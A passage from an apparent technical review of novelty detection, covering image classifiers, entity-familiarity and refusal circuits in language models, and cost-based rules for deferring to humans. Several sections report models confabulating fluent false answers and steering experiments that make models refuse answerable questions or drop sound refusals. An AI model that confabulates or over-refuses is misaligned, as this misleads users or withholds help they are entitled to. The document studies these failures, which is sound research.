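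One remedy is to flag atypical inputs, even if their density is high. The flat image has a length of 0, whereas typical images have a length of about 55, so a test based on length would flag it. However, Li and colleagues point out that the result depends on which property the designer checks. A test based on the average of an image's values would accept the flat image, because that average is close to 0 for typical images too.

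A more accurate density model isn't necessarily a better detector. Li and colleagues consider familiar inputs that follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and novel ones that follow the same distribution centred on 2. A model centred on 0 describes the familiar inputs perfectly and gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving its centre far to the left makes the fit terrible but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because the density then falls steadily from left to right. They found a similar conflict in ResNet-50's features, where deliberately worsening a density model steadily improved its detection of ImageNet-OOD.

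Fine detail can also distort the density. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, but the dogs belong to 1,000 breeds and the cats to 10. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives each dog breed 1/100 the probability of each cat breed. Dogs then look much more novel than cats, although both are familiar.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is novel depends on the ratio of its density among novel inputs to its density among familiar ones. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend such ratios as a principled method, not just a fix for density models. A designer who has no novel data must use a substitute for the novel distribution, and the ratio's reliability then depends on how well that substitute represents the novel inputs that actually turn up. The choice of features involves the same difficulty.

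### Prediction error in models of recognition memory

People are very good at recognising pictures they have seen before. In one experiment, participants viewed 10,000 pictures and then picked the familiar one from a pair with 83% accuracy. Some neurons in brain areas involved in memory respond strongly to new stimuli and less with each repetition.

Li, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Predictive Coding Model Detects Novelty on Different Levels of Representation Hierarchy*, offer an explanation for both findings. In their simplest model, the network predicts the activity of each neuron from the activity of the others, and separate error neurons compute the difference. The novelty signal is

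E(x) = ½ ‖x − Wx − ν‖²

Here x is the input, and W and ν are learned. The diagonal of W is zero, so no neuron can predict itself. Training on a stimulus lowers its error, and the error neurons respond less as the stimulus is repeated.

Suppose a network has learned that its two neurons are always equally active, so each predicts the other exactly and ν is zero. An input of (0.8, 0.8) produces no error, and neither does the much weaker input (0.2, 0.2). An input of (0.8, 0.2) produces errors of 0.6 and −0.6, so E is 0.36. The signal therefore detects a broken relationship between features rather than low activity. Like the vigilance test in adaptive resonance theory, it compares an input with an expectation, and in this network novelty increases activity in the error neurons.

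In simulations with natural images, the model could distinguish seen from unseen pictures with a capacity similar to people's. But recognising a particular picture is different from recognising a class, so a detector of this kind might flag every new photograph of a known aircraft type. Li, Tang and Bogacz note that many earlier memory models would treat a picture of a Siamese cat as novel if only a few pixels changed.

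Their hierarchical model addresses this with several layers, each predicting the activity of the layer below. The lowest layer stays fixed at the new input while the higher layers adjust until the errors settle, and each layer then has its own error. The lowest layer can detect a new arrangement of pixels, and higher layers can detect a new object. A designer would have to choose the right layer to flag an unknown aircraft but accept a new photograph of a known one. The higher layers depend on what they have learned to represent, so they may miss canards for the same reason a classifier does.

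### How far broad pretraining closes the gap

A network trained on a wide range of images is likely to have features that a narrow task would not produce. *Beyond the Class Subspace* tested this with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on a large and varied collection of images. The table gives the Mahalanobis score's FPR95, averaged over the eight single-domain collections. FPR95 is the share of familiar images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the novel ones.

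| Network | Images from other domains | New classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on the familiar classes | 25.55% | 70.12% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on the familiar classes | 22.30% | 68.30% |
| DINOv2, without fine-tuning | 1.09% | 81.21% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned with guidance from DINOv2 | 13.94% | 59.07% |

Without fine-tuning, DINOv2 almost solved the problem of images from other domains. Fine-tuning it on the familiar classes removed most of that advantage. This supports the view that narrow training discards features even when the network already has them.

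New classes in the same domain remained difficult for every network, and DINOv2 without fine-tuning did worst. Yang, Kar and colleagues say this is because DINOv2's features contain no information that separates the classes. The error rate alone cannot establish that, because the features may contain the difference along with many irrelevant directions that obscure it. An oracle like the one Li and colleagues used could show which explanation is right.

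The two kinds of training can be combined. *Domain Feature Collapse* proposes filtering in two stages. The unmodified DINOv2 first rejects images from other domains, and then a detector based on the fine-tuned classifier looks for new classes. The guided network in the table has only one stage. It learns both to classify images and to predict the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the familiar classes, so it doesn't need DINOv2 after training. Guided training improved both figures for ResNet-50, but the detector still flagged 59% of familiar images when it caught 95% of images from new classes in the same domain.

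Li and colleagues found a similar limit at a larger scale. Scaling up reduced both kinds of error but did not eliminate either. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, a detector based on maximum softmax probability accepted 77.4% of the novel images in ImageNet-OOD when it used ResNet-50, and 56.2% when it used the largest version of DINOv2. The oracle's error for that DINOv2 model was still above 5%, and the best of six ordinary detectors consistently did worse than the oracle.

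Some of the benefit comes from pretraining on the same classes that are treated as novel in the test. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD's images are taken, although accuracy on the familiar classes hardly differed. An operator can benefit from such pretraining too, because a network pretrained on photographs of many aircraft may well have a feature for canards even if none of its ten final classes has them. The results are weaker evidence about a newly designed aircraft whose shape appears nowhere in the pretraining data.

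## Unfamiliar inputs in language models

Language models train on far more varied data than most image classifiers, and they develop features for many individual people, places and works. They still receive questions about things they have learned nothing about, and the novel input is often an unfamiliar name in an ordinary sentence. A language model can nearly always produce a fluent reply, because the first stage of its training rewards plausible continuations of text. Researchers call a fluent but false answer a hallucination or a confabulation. The model can instead defer by replying that it doesn't have the answer.

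### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The closest naturally occurring example of the proposal is in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024. When a name doesn't produce the usual internal response, the model refuses to answer. Anthropic researchers discovered this in 2025 by expressing the model's internal activity as dictionary features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and tracing how the features raise or lower each other's activation.

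They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is invented, and the model apologised that it had no record of such a person. When they removed the chat format and gave it the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball". The refusal therefore depends on fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The circuit behind it works as follows:

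1. Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, so these are on by default in any conversation.
2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. They too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.
3. If the model has learned about the person, the name also activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.
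4. Other features respond to the topic of sport and push the model towards naming one. They determine the reply only if the "can't answer" features are weak enough.

Michael Jordan's name activates the features in step 3, and the model answers "basketball". Suppose the "can't answer" activity is 7 minus 10 times the known-entity activation, with a minimum of 0, and the model refuses whenever this activity is above 3. Batkin's name gives a known-entity activation of 0, so the "can't answer" activity is 7 and the model refuses. Jordan's name gives an activation of 0.9, which lowers the activity to 0, so the model answers. A half-familiar name with an activation of 0.5 lowers it to 2, so the model answers then too.

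The researchers artificially changed the activity of these features to test whether they control the reply. When they strengthened the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it refuse to answer the question about Jordan. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they have identified only part of the mechanism.

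The circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image classification that he didn't write. It refused to answer the same question about Josh Batson, who is less well known. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the known-answer features, and when the researchers suppressed these enough, the model refused the Karpathy question too.

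### Features that respond to unknown names

Other language models have features that respond to unknown names, so unfamiliarity can also produce a positive signal. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such features in two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2, with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. This definition depends on what the model can recall, not on how famous the entity is.

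They then used sparse autoencoders to list the features active at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each name. For each feature, they calculated a separation score, the share of unknown entities that activate it minus the share of known ones. A feature active for 80% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. They reversed the subtraction to find features for known entities. After excluding features active on more than 2% of random tokens, they chose the feature whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest.

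One of the chosen features was active for unknown names of all four types, including "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the song "Turquoise Submarine", but not for the real names they imitate. A second feature had the opposite pattern. The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers. As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. These songs activated the unknown-entity features more often and the known-entity features less often.

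The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, before fine-tuning, but their features also affected the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by adding a feature's direction to its internal activity while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. In the smaller Gemma model, adding the unknown-entity direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for every type of entity. Adding the known-entity direction lowered the rate slightly, and changing the weights so that the model could no longer write to the unknown-entity direction lowered it a lot. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

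The rate of almost 100% comes from questions about unknown entities, so it does not measure how often steering would make the model refuse questions it could answer. Ferrando and colleagues do give an example in which the model refuses a question about a well-known basketball player. The added direction was about twice as large as the model's normal activity at that point, so ordinary activation of the feature may have less influence.

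They found that part of the effect likely runs through attention heads, the parts of a language model that copy information between tokens. Some of these heads copy facts from a name to the end of the question, and they attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to a known name, while adding the known-entity direction increased it. If a model fails to recognise a name, it can therefore also lose some access to any facts it has stored about that name.

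An unknown-entity feature may be an absence feature, like those in image classifiers, so it does not necessarily contradict the idea that novelty begins with missing activation. The unfamiliar-name features in Claude 3.5 Haiku appear to be absence features, since a name activates them and recognition suppresses them. Ferrando and colleagues did not establish how Gemma computes its unknown-entity feature. A detector that read this feature would still have to treat high activation as the sign of novelty, and a detector that added up all activity could miss the signal.

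### More active features under unusual text

Novel inputs tend to produce fewer strong activations in image classifiers, but unusual text can increase the number of active features in language models. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with misspelled text in *At the Edge of Understanding*. Large language models have trained on so much text that it is hard to say what would be new to them, so the researchers first trained a small model, with 25 million parameters, only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories by GPT-4 that they expected to contain no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how words were divided into tokens.

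They then chose a share of the words and added one typo to each by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, or changing the capitalisation. None of these edits changed a word's length. To count active features, they used a sparse autoencoder trained with a penalty on total activation. A TopK autoencoder would not have suited this count because it caps the number of active features for each token.

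The number of distinct features active anywhere in a passage rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. When every word had a typo, the count was nearly 30% higher than for the clean text, averaged over 50 passages with 50 random sets of typos each. Suresh and colleagues call the extra features spurious because the content of the stories had not changed.

The result conflicts less with the vision experiments than it first seems. Suresh and colleagues counted every feature with any activation, and novel images can also activate more units than familiar ones if weak responses count. The extra features in misspelled text may be weakly active too, but a simple count doesn't measure activation strength.

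Suresh and colleagues combine the autoencoder's rebuilding error with the activity of rare features in what they call an energy score. It is unrelated to the energy score for logits:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here x is the model's internal activity at one token, z is the list of feature activations and Dz is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. The constant s is the median error on the training data, so the first term is 1 for a typical error. In the second term, pᵢ is the share of training examples that activate feature i. A feature active on half of them has weight log 1 = 0, and one active on 1% has weight log 99, or about 4.6. Features active on more than half have negative weights.

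Suppose a familiar token has the median error and activates one feature, which is active on 20% of the training data, at a strength of 2. Its score is 1 + 2 × 1.39 = 3.8. A misspelled token has 1.5 times the median error and activates the same feature at a strength of only 1.5, but it also activates a second feature, which is active on 1% of the training data, at a strength of 1. Its score is 1.5 + 2.1 + 4.6 = 8.2. The expected feature is weaker, but most of the increase in the score comes from the second feature, which would not normally be active.

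In the small model, the average score rose from 527.9 for clean stories to 568.7 when half the words had typos. Changes of style also raised it, to 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing clean passages from misspelled ones.

| Score | 20% of words misspelled | 80% of words misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| SAE energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.762 | 0.982 |
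| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score is modestly better than the Mahalanobis score, but both work well only when the text is badly damaged. The energy scores of clean and misspelled stories overlapped more in Llama 3.1 8B, probably because its much larger training set included many typos.

Even so, typos made Llama much less accurate on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Suresh and colleagues added typos only to the questions. When 5% of the words were misspelled, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.01%. GPT-4o mini fell from 82.10% to 74.85%, and GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.26% to 86.45%. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be less sensitive to typos.

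A second test suggests that the large drop for Llama is not typical. On MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU designed to avoid questions that models may have seen in training, Llama's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3% when 75% of the words were misspelled. That is less than half the drop on the original benchmark, despite far more typos. Llama may have relied partly on memorised wording in the original questions, which typos would disrupt. The number of active features rose as accuracy fell in both tests, but typos could have caused both changes, so the extra features may not have caused the errors.

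Typos, like fog in a photograph, leave the correct answer unchanged, and Llama still answered correctly about half the time at the 5% level. A high energy score is therefore a reason to expect lower accuracy, but the model may still answer correctly.

### Familiarity and correct answers

The Karpathy example shows that a model can recognize a name and still answer incorrectly. A model might also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. Four studies from 2026 measured how poorly familiarity can predict correctness.

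Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The questions concerned athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each group. Brzezinka measured how widely activity was spread across the units of a layer at the end of the question, before the model had produced any of its answer:

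pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ², concentration = Σ pᵢ²

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i. Dividing 1 by the concentration gives the effective number of active units. Activations of (3, 1, 0, 0) give shares of 0.9 and 0.1, a concentration of 0.82 and about 1.2 effective units. Activations of (1, 1, 1, 1) give 4 effective units. Halving every activation leaves the result unchanged, so this measure depends only on how activity is distributed, not on the total amount. Brzezinka also used the entropy of the shares, which has the same property.

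The better of the two measures separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every group and model. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results explains part of this, but the AUROC for athletes was still 0.93 to 0.97 when Brzezinka chose the layer on half of the names and tested it on the other half. The measures separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, so the result doesn't depend mainly on the names being invented. Brzezinka reports each AUROC in whichever direction puts it above 0.5, so the figures show that the spread of activity differs, but not that activity is always more widely spread for unfamiliar names.

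The models' answers were far less reliable than this signal. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and used another language model to judge the answers. The table shows for how many of the 42 athletes all five answers were correct.

| Bielik model | AUROC, famous vs invented athletes | All correct, strict judging | All correct, lenient judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0 | 6 |
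| 4.5B | 0.984 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 19 | 33 |

The strict judge counted answers cut off by the length limit as wrong, so its figures are probably too low. But the smaller models also made real errors, such as crediting the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. His name was familiar to the model, and the spread of activity did not indicate that the title was false.

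Among the famous athletes, the spread predicted the largest model's errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.681. The model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer did about as well, at 0.701. A classifier trained on the internal activity reached 0.929, but the model gave wrong answers for only nine athletes, so Brzezinka treats this result as suggestive. Semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, reached up to 0.87, but on a different and probably easier test that covered all 126 athletes, including the invented ones.

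The Bielik models also made almost no use of the familiarity signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, they refused twice and hedged once. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals, but with the same prompt Gemma-4-12B refused in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. A model can therefore have a clear internal signal that a name is unfamiliar without having learned to defer in response.

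Familiarity is also a matter of degree. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, sorted 1,200 real Polish entities into ten levels of popularity by their Wikipedia page views and added 240 invented ones. In Bielik-11B, a familiarity score read from the model's internal activity had a rank correlation of 0.57 with page views. In the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, which don't specialise in Polish, the correlation was at most 0.11. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another, so the score appears to reflect the text a model was trained on.

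Bielik-11B's accuracy also rose with popularity, from 6% for the least popular tenth of the entities to 68% for the most popular tenth. Familiarity therefore helps predict whether an answer will be correct, but nearly a third of the answers about the most popular entities were still wrong. Methods that examined the finished answer predicted errors better on average than those that used only the question.

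Brzezinka also controlled refusals in Gemma-4-12B by adding or subtracting a single familiarity direction at one layer. This raised the refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100% and lowered it for unknown names from 73% to 0%. Suppressing these refusals did not supply the missing facts, so the model answered questions that there was good reason to refuse.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, examined answers to MMLU questions instead of names. They classed the quarter of answers where the model's probabilities for the four options were most concentrated as confident, and the quarter where they were most even as uncertain. Using confident correct answers as the baseline, they then looked for autoencoder features that were more active on uncertain correct answers and for features that were more active on confident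 wrong answers.

In Llama 3.1 8B, 700 features met only the first condition, 255 met only the second and 102 met both. Patel and colleagues tested their roles by setting them to zero:

- **Uncertainty only:** removing a single feature could lower accuracy by as much as 10.21 percentage points.
- **Incorrectness only:** 68% of the features tested had almost no effect on accuracy.
- **Both:** removing 55 selected features raised accuracy by 1.1 points and made the model much more confident.

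The second group may not be a stable category. When the researchers divided answers at the median uncertainty instead of using only the highest and lowest quarters, 7.5% of the group's features stayed in it, and most of the others joined the third group. The researchers also kept only features that were *more* active when the model was uncertain or wrong, so they could not find any whose inactivity signals an error.

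Three of the features linked to both conditions predicted correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.79. Answering only the 53% of questions that these features marked as safest raised the model's accuracy from 62% to 81%. However, the model would have answered about 41% of the withheld questions correctly, so even a fairly good signal leads to many unnecessary refusals.

Internal activity may also predict errors only because it reflects how hard the question looks. Kazei (2026) controlled for this in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* by comparing classifiers trained on internal activity with classifiers that used only properties of the question, such as its wording, topic and expected difficulty. The 784 questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended.

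For Qwen3-1.7B, internal activity gave a 7.4-percentage-point improvement in predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, but only a 2.4-point improvement in predicting whether an answer would be correct, which was within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, on two other sets of questions, internal activity improved the prediction of correct answers by 21 to 25 points. Llama 3's fine-tuning included refusals for questions that the model had answered confidently but wrongly, and Kazei found no similar step in the reports on the other models. This may explain the difference, but the experiment did not test it.

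All 147 of Qwen's refusals were for questions about events after its training data ended. It never refused a question about an obscure earlier fact, although it got about two-thirds of these wrong. Cues such as a recent year, rather than missing knowledge, appear to have triggered the refusals. Kazei also found no concentrated feature for confabulation in Qwen and concluded that the model attempts an answer by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, refuses by default unless recognition suppresses the refusal.

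Kazei made Qwen begin every reply with a refusal by changing the model's internal activity once, but only about a third of these replies continued as refusals. Just forcing the same opening words had the same success rate. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction turned most refusals into confabulations and left correct answers intact. The direction therefore controls how the reply begins, not what the model can recall.

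### What is missing when a name is unfamiliar

The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* compares the features active for known and invented names in the base version of Gemma 2 2B. The sentence about Michael Jordan activated 5,804 features, and the one about the invented Michael Batkin activated 7,035. The invented name activated more features in all five English pairs. Five pairs are few, and an invented name may break into more tokens, which would raise the count by itself. But the result does not support the idea that an unfamiliar name produces less activity overall.

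The sentence about Batkin lacked 4,697 features that were active for Jordan. Adding them at twice their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the most likely answer. At five times their normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6%, probably because such a large change disrupted the model's other activity.

Most of the missing activity seems to be specific to each person. The post identifies 106 features that were active for Jordan, Obama and Einstein but for none of the invented names. Removing them hardly affected the answer about Jordan. This result is compatible with the general known-entity feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in the same model, because a feature can indicate that a name is familiar without encoding any facts about the person.

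In these models, missing activation means that the network has not recognised a particular thing, even though the rest of the input may activate its features as usual. Batkin's name appears in a normal English question about sport, and the model has features for names, questions and sports, so a detector based on total activity would be unlikely to flag it. Claude 3.5 Haiku can respond to the missing recognition because a name activates its unfamiliar-name features until recognition suppresses them. This resembles the comparison of an input with an expectation in adaptive resonance theory.

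The expectation also has to match the question. Recognising Karpathy's name would be enough to answer a question about his profession, but naming one of his papers requires a more specific memory. A model that checks only the name will treat both questions as familiar.

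## When a novelty signal should lead to deference

Even when an input is unfamiliar, deferring takes up someone's time and delays the answer. Whether a low reading is a good reason to defer (premise 4) therefore depends on how harmful errors are compared with that time and delay. C. K. Chow worked out the basic trade-off in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input instead of labelling it.

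### The deference rule

In the simplest version of Chow's problem, a correct label has a loss of 0, a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that the best policy is to reject an input if its most probable class has a probability of 1 − c or less. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and a rejection loss of 0.2, where the system should predict the positive class only if its probability is above 0.8. At exactly 0.8, the chance of a wrong label is 0.2, so labelling and rejecting have the same expected loss.

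Chow's rule assumes that every input belongs to a known class. To adapt it to novel inputs, let p be the probability that an input is novel, L the loss from acting on a novel input, and c the cost of deferring. Acting has an expected loss of pL, so the system should defer when

pL > c

For example, if mislabelling a new aircraft type is 50 times as bad as deferring to an analyst, the classifier should defer whenever the probability of novelty is above 2%.

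This version of the rule makes four assumptions:

- The system always errs on novel inputs and never on familiar ones.
- The person who receives the case always avoids the loss.
- Deferring costs the same whether or not the input is novel.
- The system has an accurate value for p.

*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow's rule assumes complete knowledge of the relevant probabilities, which designers usually lack, and cites evidence that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly wrong. Converting a familiarity score into a probability of novelty requires an estimate of how common novel inputs are, which training data made up only of familiar inputs cannot provide.

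Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best policy for a system that can also make errors on familiar inputs. They allow deferring to cost one amount on a familiar input and another on a novel one. The system should defer when

r + (L − cost of deferring on a novel input) × p/(1 − p) > cost of deferring on a familiar input

Here r is the expected loss from the system's answer if the input is familiar. If r is zero and the loss from deferring is c whether the input is novel or familiar, the condition becomes (L − c) × p/(1 − p) > c, which simplifies to pL > c.

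### A worked example

Suppose 1% of a classifier's inputs are novel, and its detector catches 52% of these while flagging 5% of the familiar ones. These detection rates are realistic, since the SAID detector of Karmacharya and colleagues missed 47.8% of NINCO's novel images at that false alarm rate. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are novel and 9,900 are familiar:

| | Novel | Familiar | Probability of novelty |
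|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 52 | 495 | 9.5% |
| No alarm | 48 | 9,405 | 0.5% |

After an alarm, the system should defer if the loss from acting on a novel input is more than about 10.5 times the loss from deferring. The absence of an alarm only lowers the probability of novelty from 1% to about 0.5%, because the detector misses nearly half of the novel inputs. If the loss from acting on a novel input is more than about 200 times the loss from deferring, the system should defer even without an alarm.

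The detector therefore affects the decision only when the loss is between about 10.5 and 200 times the cost. The next table gives the total cost of three policies over the 10,000 inputs.

| Loss from acting on a novel input | Always act | Defer after an alarm | Always defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5c | 500c | 787c | 10,000c |
| 50c | 5,000c | 2,947c | 10,000c |
| 1,000c | 100,000c | 48,547c | 10,000c |

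At 5c, following the alarms costs more than ignoring them. At 1,000c, following them costs half as much as always acting, but always deferring costs far less than either.

A designer can also adjust the detector's threshold to the stakes. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls this threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and argues that a system is badly built if its operators cannot change the threshold when the stakes change. Suppose a stricter familiarity threshold catches 95% of the novel inputs but flags 48% of the familiar ones. (SAID's result would describe this threshold instead if Karmacharya and colleagues calculated FPR95 the way OpenOOD's software probably does.) At a loss of 1,000c, deferring after an alarm brings the total to 9,847c, slightly less than always deferring. At a loss of 50c, the total is 5,097c, slightly more than with no detector.

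The break-even point also depends on how hard the novel inputs are to detect and how common they are. On SSB-hard, SAID detected only about 16% of the novel images, so an alarm would raise the probability of novelty to about 3%, and the loss would have to exceed 32c to justify deferring. With the original detection rates, an alarm means a 54% chance of novelty if 10% of inputs are novel, but only a 1% chance if 0.1% are. An operator who doesn't know the proportion of novel inputs to within a factor of ten can't tell whether an alarm justifies deferring when the loss is 50c.

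### Novelty and danger

Acting on a novel input is often harmless. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can usually clean an unfamiliar rug. If acting goes wrong on only one in five novel inputs, an alarm justifies deferring only when the loss from a bad action is at least about 53 times the loss from deferring, instead of 10.5 times.

Many errors also occur on familiar inputs. If the classifier in the example mislabels 10% of familiar inputs, it makes 990 errors on them and at most 100 on novel ones. Even a perfect novelty detector would not catch those 990 errors.

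Franc and colleagues therefore recommend using two scores, one for the risk of error on a familiar input and one for novelty. On synthetic data, they required each method to accept at least 70% of the familiar inputs and at most 20% of the novel ones, then measured the error rate on the familiar inputs it accepted. A novelty score alone had an error rate of 15.7%, and a combination of the two scores had 13.3%. An error-risk score alone could not meet the requirements.

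The same test shows how much a ranking of detectors can depend on the metric. The pure novelty score had a higher AUROC than the pure error-risk score (0.88 versus 0.76) but a lower OSCR (0.82 versus 0.86), an open-set metric that also accounts for correct classification.

### Learning to defer

Deferring helps only if the person makes fewer serious errors than the system. Suppose an analyst identifies a new aircraft type only 40% of the time. After an alarm in the worked example, deferring would then be worthwhile only if the loss from an error exceeded about 26 times the cost of asking.

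Passing cases to a weaker expert can make the combined system worse. In a test from *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), an image classifier with 67.57% accuracy could defer to a dog specialist that was right on only 34.10% of all the images. Deferring a random quarter of the images lowered overall accuracy to 61.45%, and choosing them by the classifier's confidence lowered it to 63.69%. One of the paper's own methods reached 66.51%, still below the classifier alone.

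Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a system to account for the expert's accuracy. They prove that if all errors are equally bad and asking the expert carries no penalty, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as its own best guess. A classifier that is 70% sure of a label should defer to an expert who is right on 90% of such inputs, but not to one who is right on 60%. The expert may have information that the classifier lacks, such as a patient's history.

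To learn this rule, the system needs training examples with both the correct label and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to the classifier and train it with the loss

−log(probability of the correct class) − [expert correct] × log(probability of "defer")

The bracket is 1 if the expert answered correctly and 0 if not, so "defer" earns credit only on examples the expert got right. With ideal training, each class output is the probability of that class divided by 1 + e, where e is the expert's chance of being right, and the "defer" output is e/(1 + e). In the example with a 90% expert, the most likely class gets 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 and "defer" gets 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, so the system defers.

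Training the classifier and the deferral rule together can work better than adding a rule to a finished classifier. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of patients or images, the first of which the expert always labels correctly. A simple classifier trained on both groups may do badly on each. If training takes the expert into account, the classifier can leave the first group to the expert and concentrate on the second.

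However, the system learns the expert's strengths from training examples, so it may not be able to estimate reliably whether it or the expert will do better on a novel input. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested learned deferral on blurred and noisy images, which differed from the training images in quality but not in class. One method sometimes deferred less often when the researchers lowered the penalty for deferring, and another did particularly badly on noisy images. The paper concludes that learned deferral struggles on out-of-distribution images, which limits its practical use. A separate novelty score may therefore still be necessary.

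### Inverse reward design

Unlike a classifier, a robot can take actions that change what happens next. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer has written a reward function, a rule that scores the robot's behaviour. The designer thought about grass and dirt but forgot that the robot might encounter lava. A robot that takes the reward function literally may drive straight through the lava.

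Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. That environment contained no lava, so rewards that penalise lava heavily would have produced the same behaviour there as rewards that ignore it, and the robot treats them as equally plausible. Inverse reward design keeps this uncertainty, whereas ordinary training would settle on a single weight for lava, as it does for canards.

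The robot then chooses the plan that does best under the worst of the plausible rewards. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the score, and the robot can take 6 steps across two cells of lava or 10 steps around them. If the plausible values of a lava cell are −10, 0 and +5, the short route scores −26, −6 or +4, while the detour always scores −10. The short route's worst score is −26 and the detour's is −10, so the robot takes the detour.

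Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The training maps had 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. In the harder tests, the robots received 50 numbers describing each cell instead of a lava feature. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even though nobody had told either to avoid it.

Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the known terrains and the reward depended on that classification. Forcing lava into a familiar class can give it the value of a target cell and makes the uncertainty about lava harder to recover.

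The paper's experiments don't guarantee that the method is safe, and they used only linear rewards. The method also requires a set of candidate rewards that includes a good approximation of the true one. The cautious robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as "a giant pot of gold". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important, but their robot avoids the unfamiliar terrain without asking anyone.

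### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, add a mentor who can choose actions for the agent. The agent considers many models of how the world might work and gives each a probability based on its observations. At each step:

1. It takes the most probable models until together they account for more than a fixed share β of the total probability, such as 95%.
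2. It finds the plan with the best worst-case reward among those models.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do.
4. It defers if the mentor's result beats its own worst-case result by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case result is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's plan eventually performs at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that for any event in a broad class, if the event has never happened and β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if the designer cannot describe it.

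The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens and gives zero reward from then on. No observation made before the event can rule this model out, so if β is high enough, the agent keeps it in its set. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent will choose another plan or defer.

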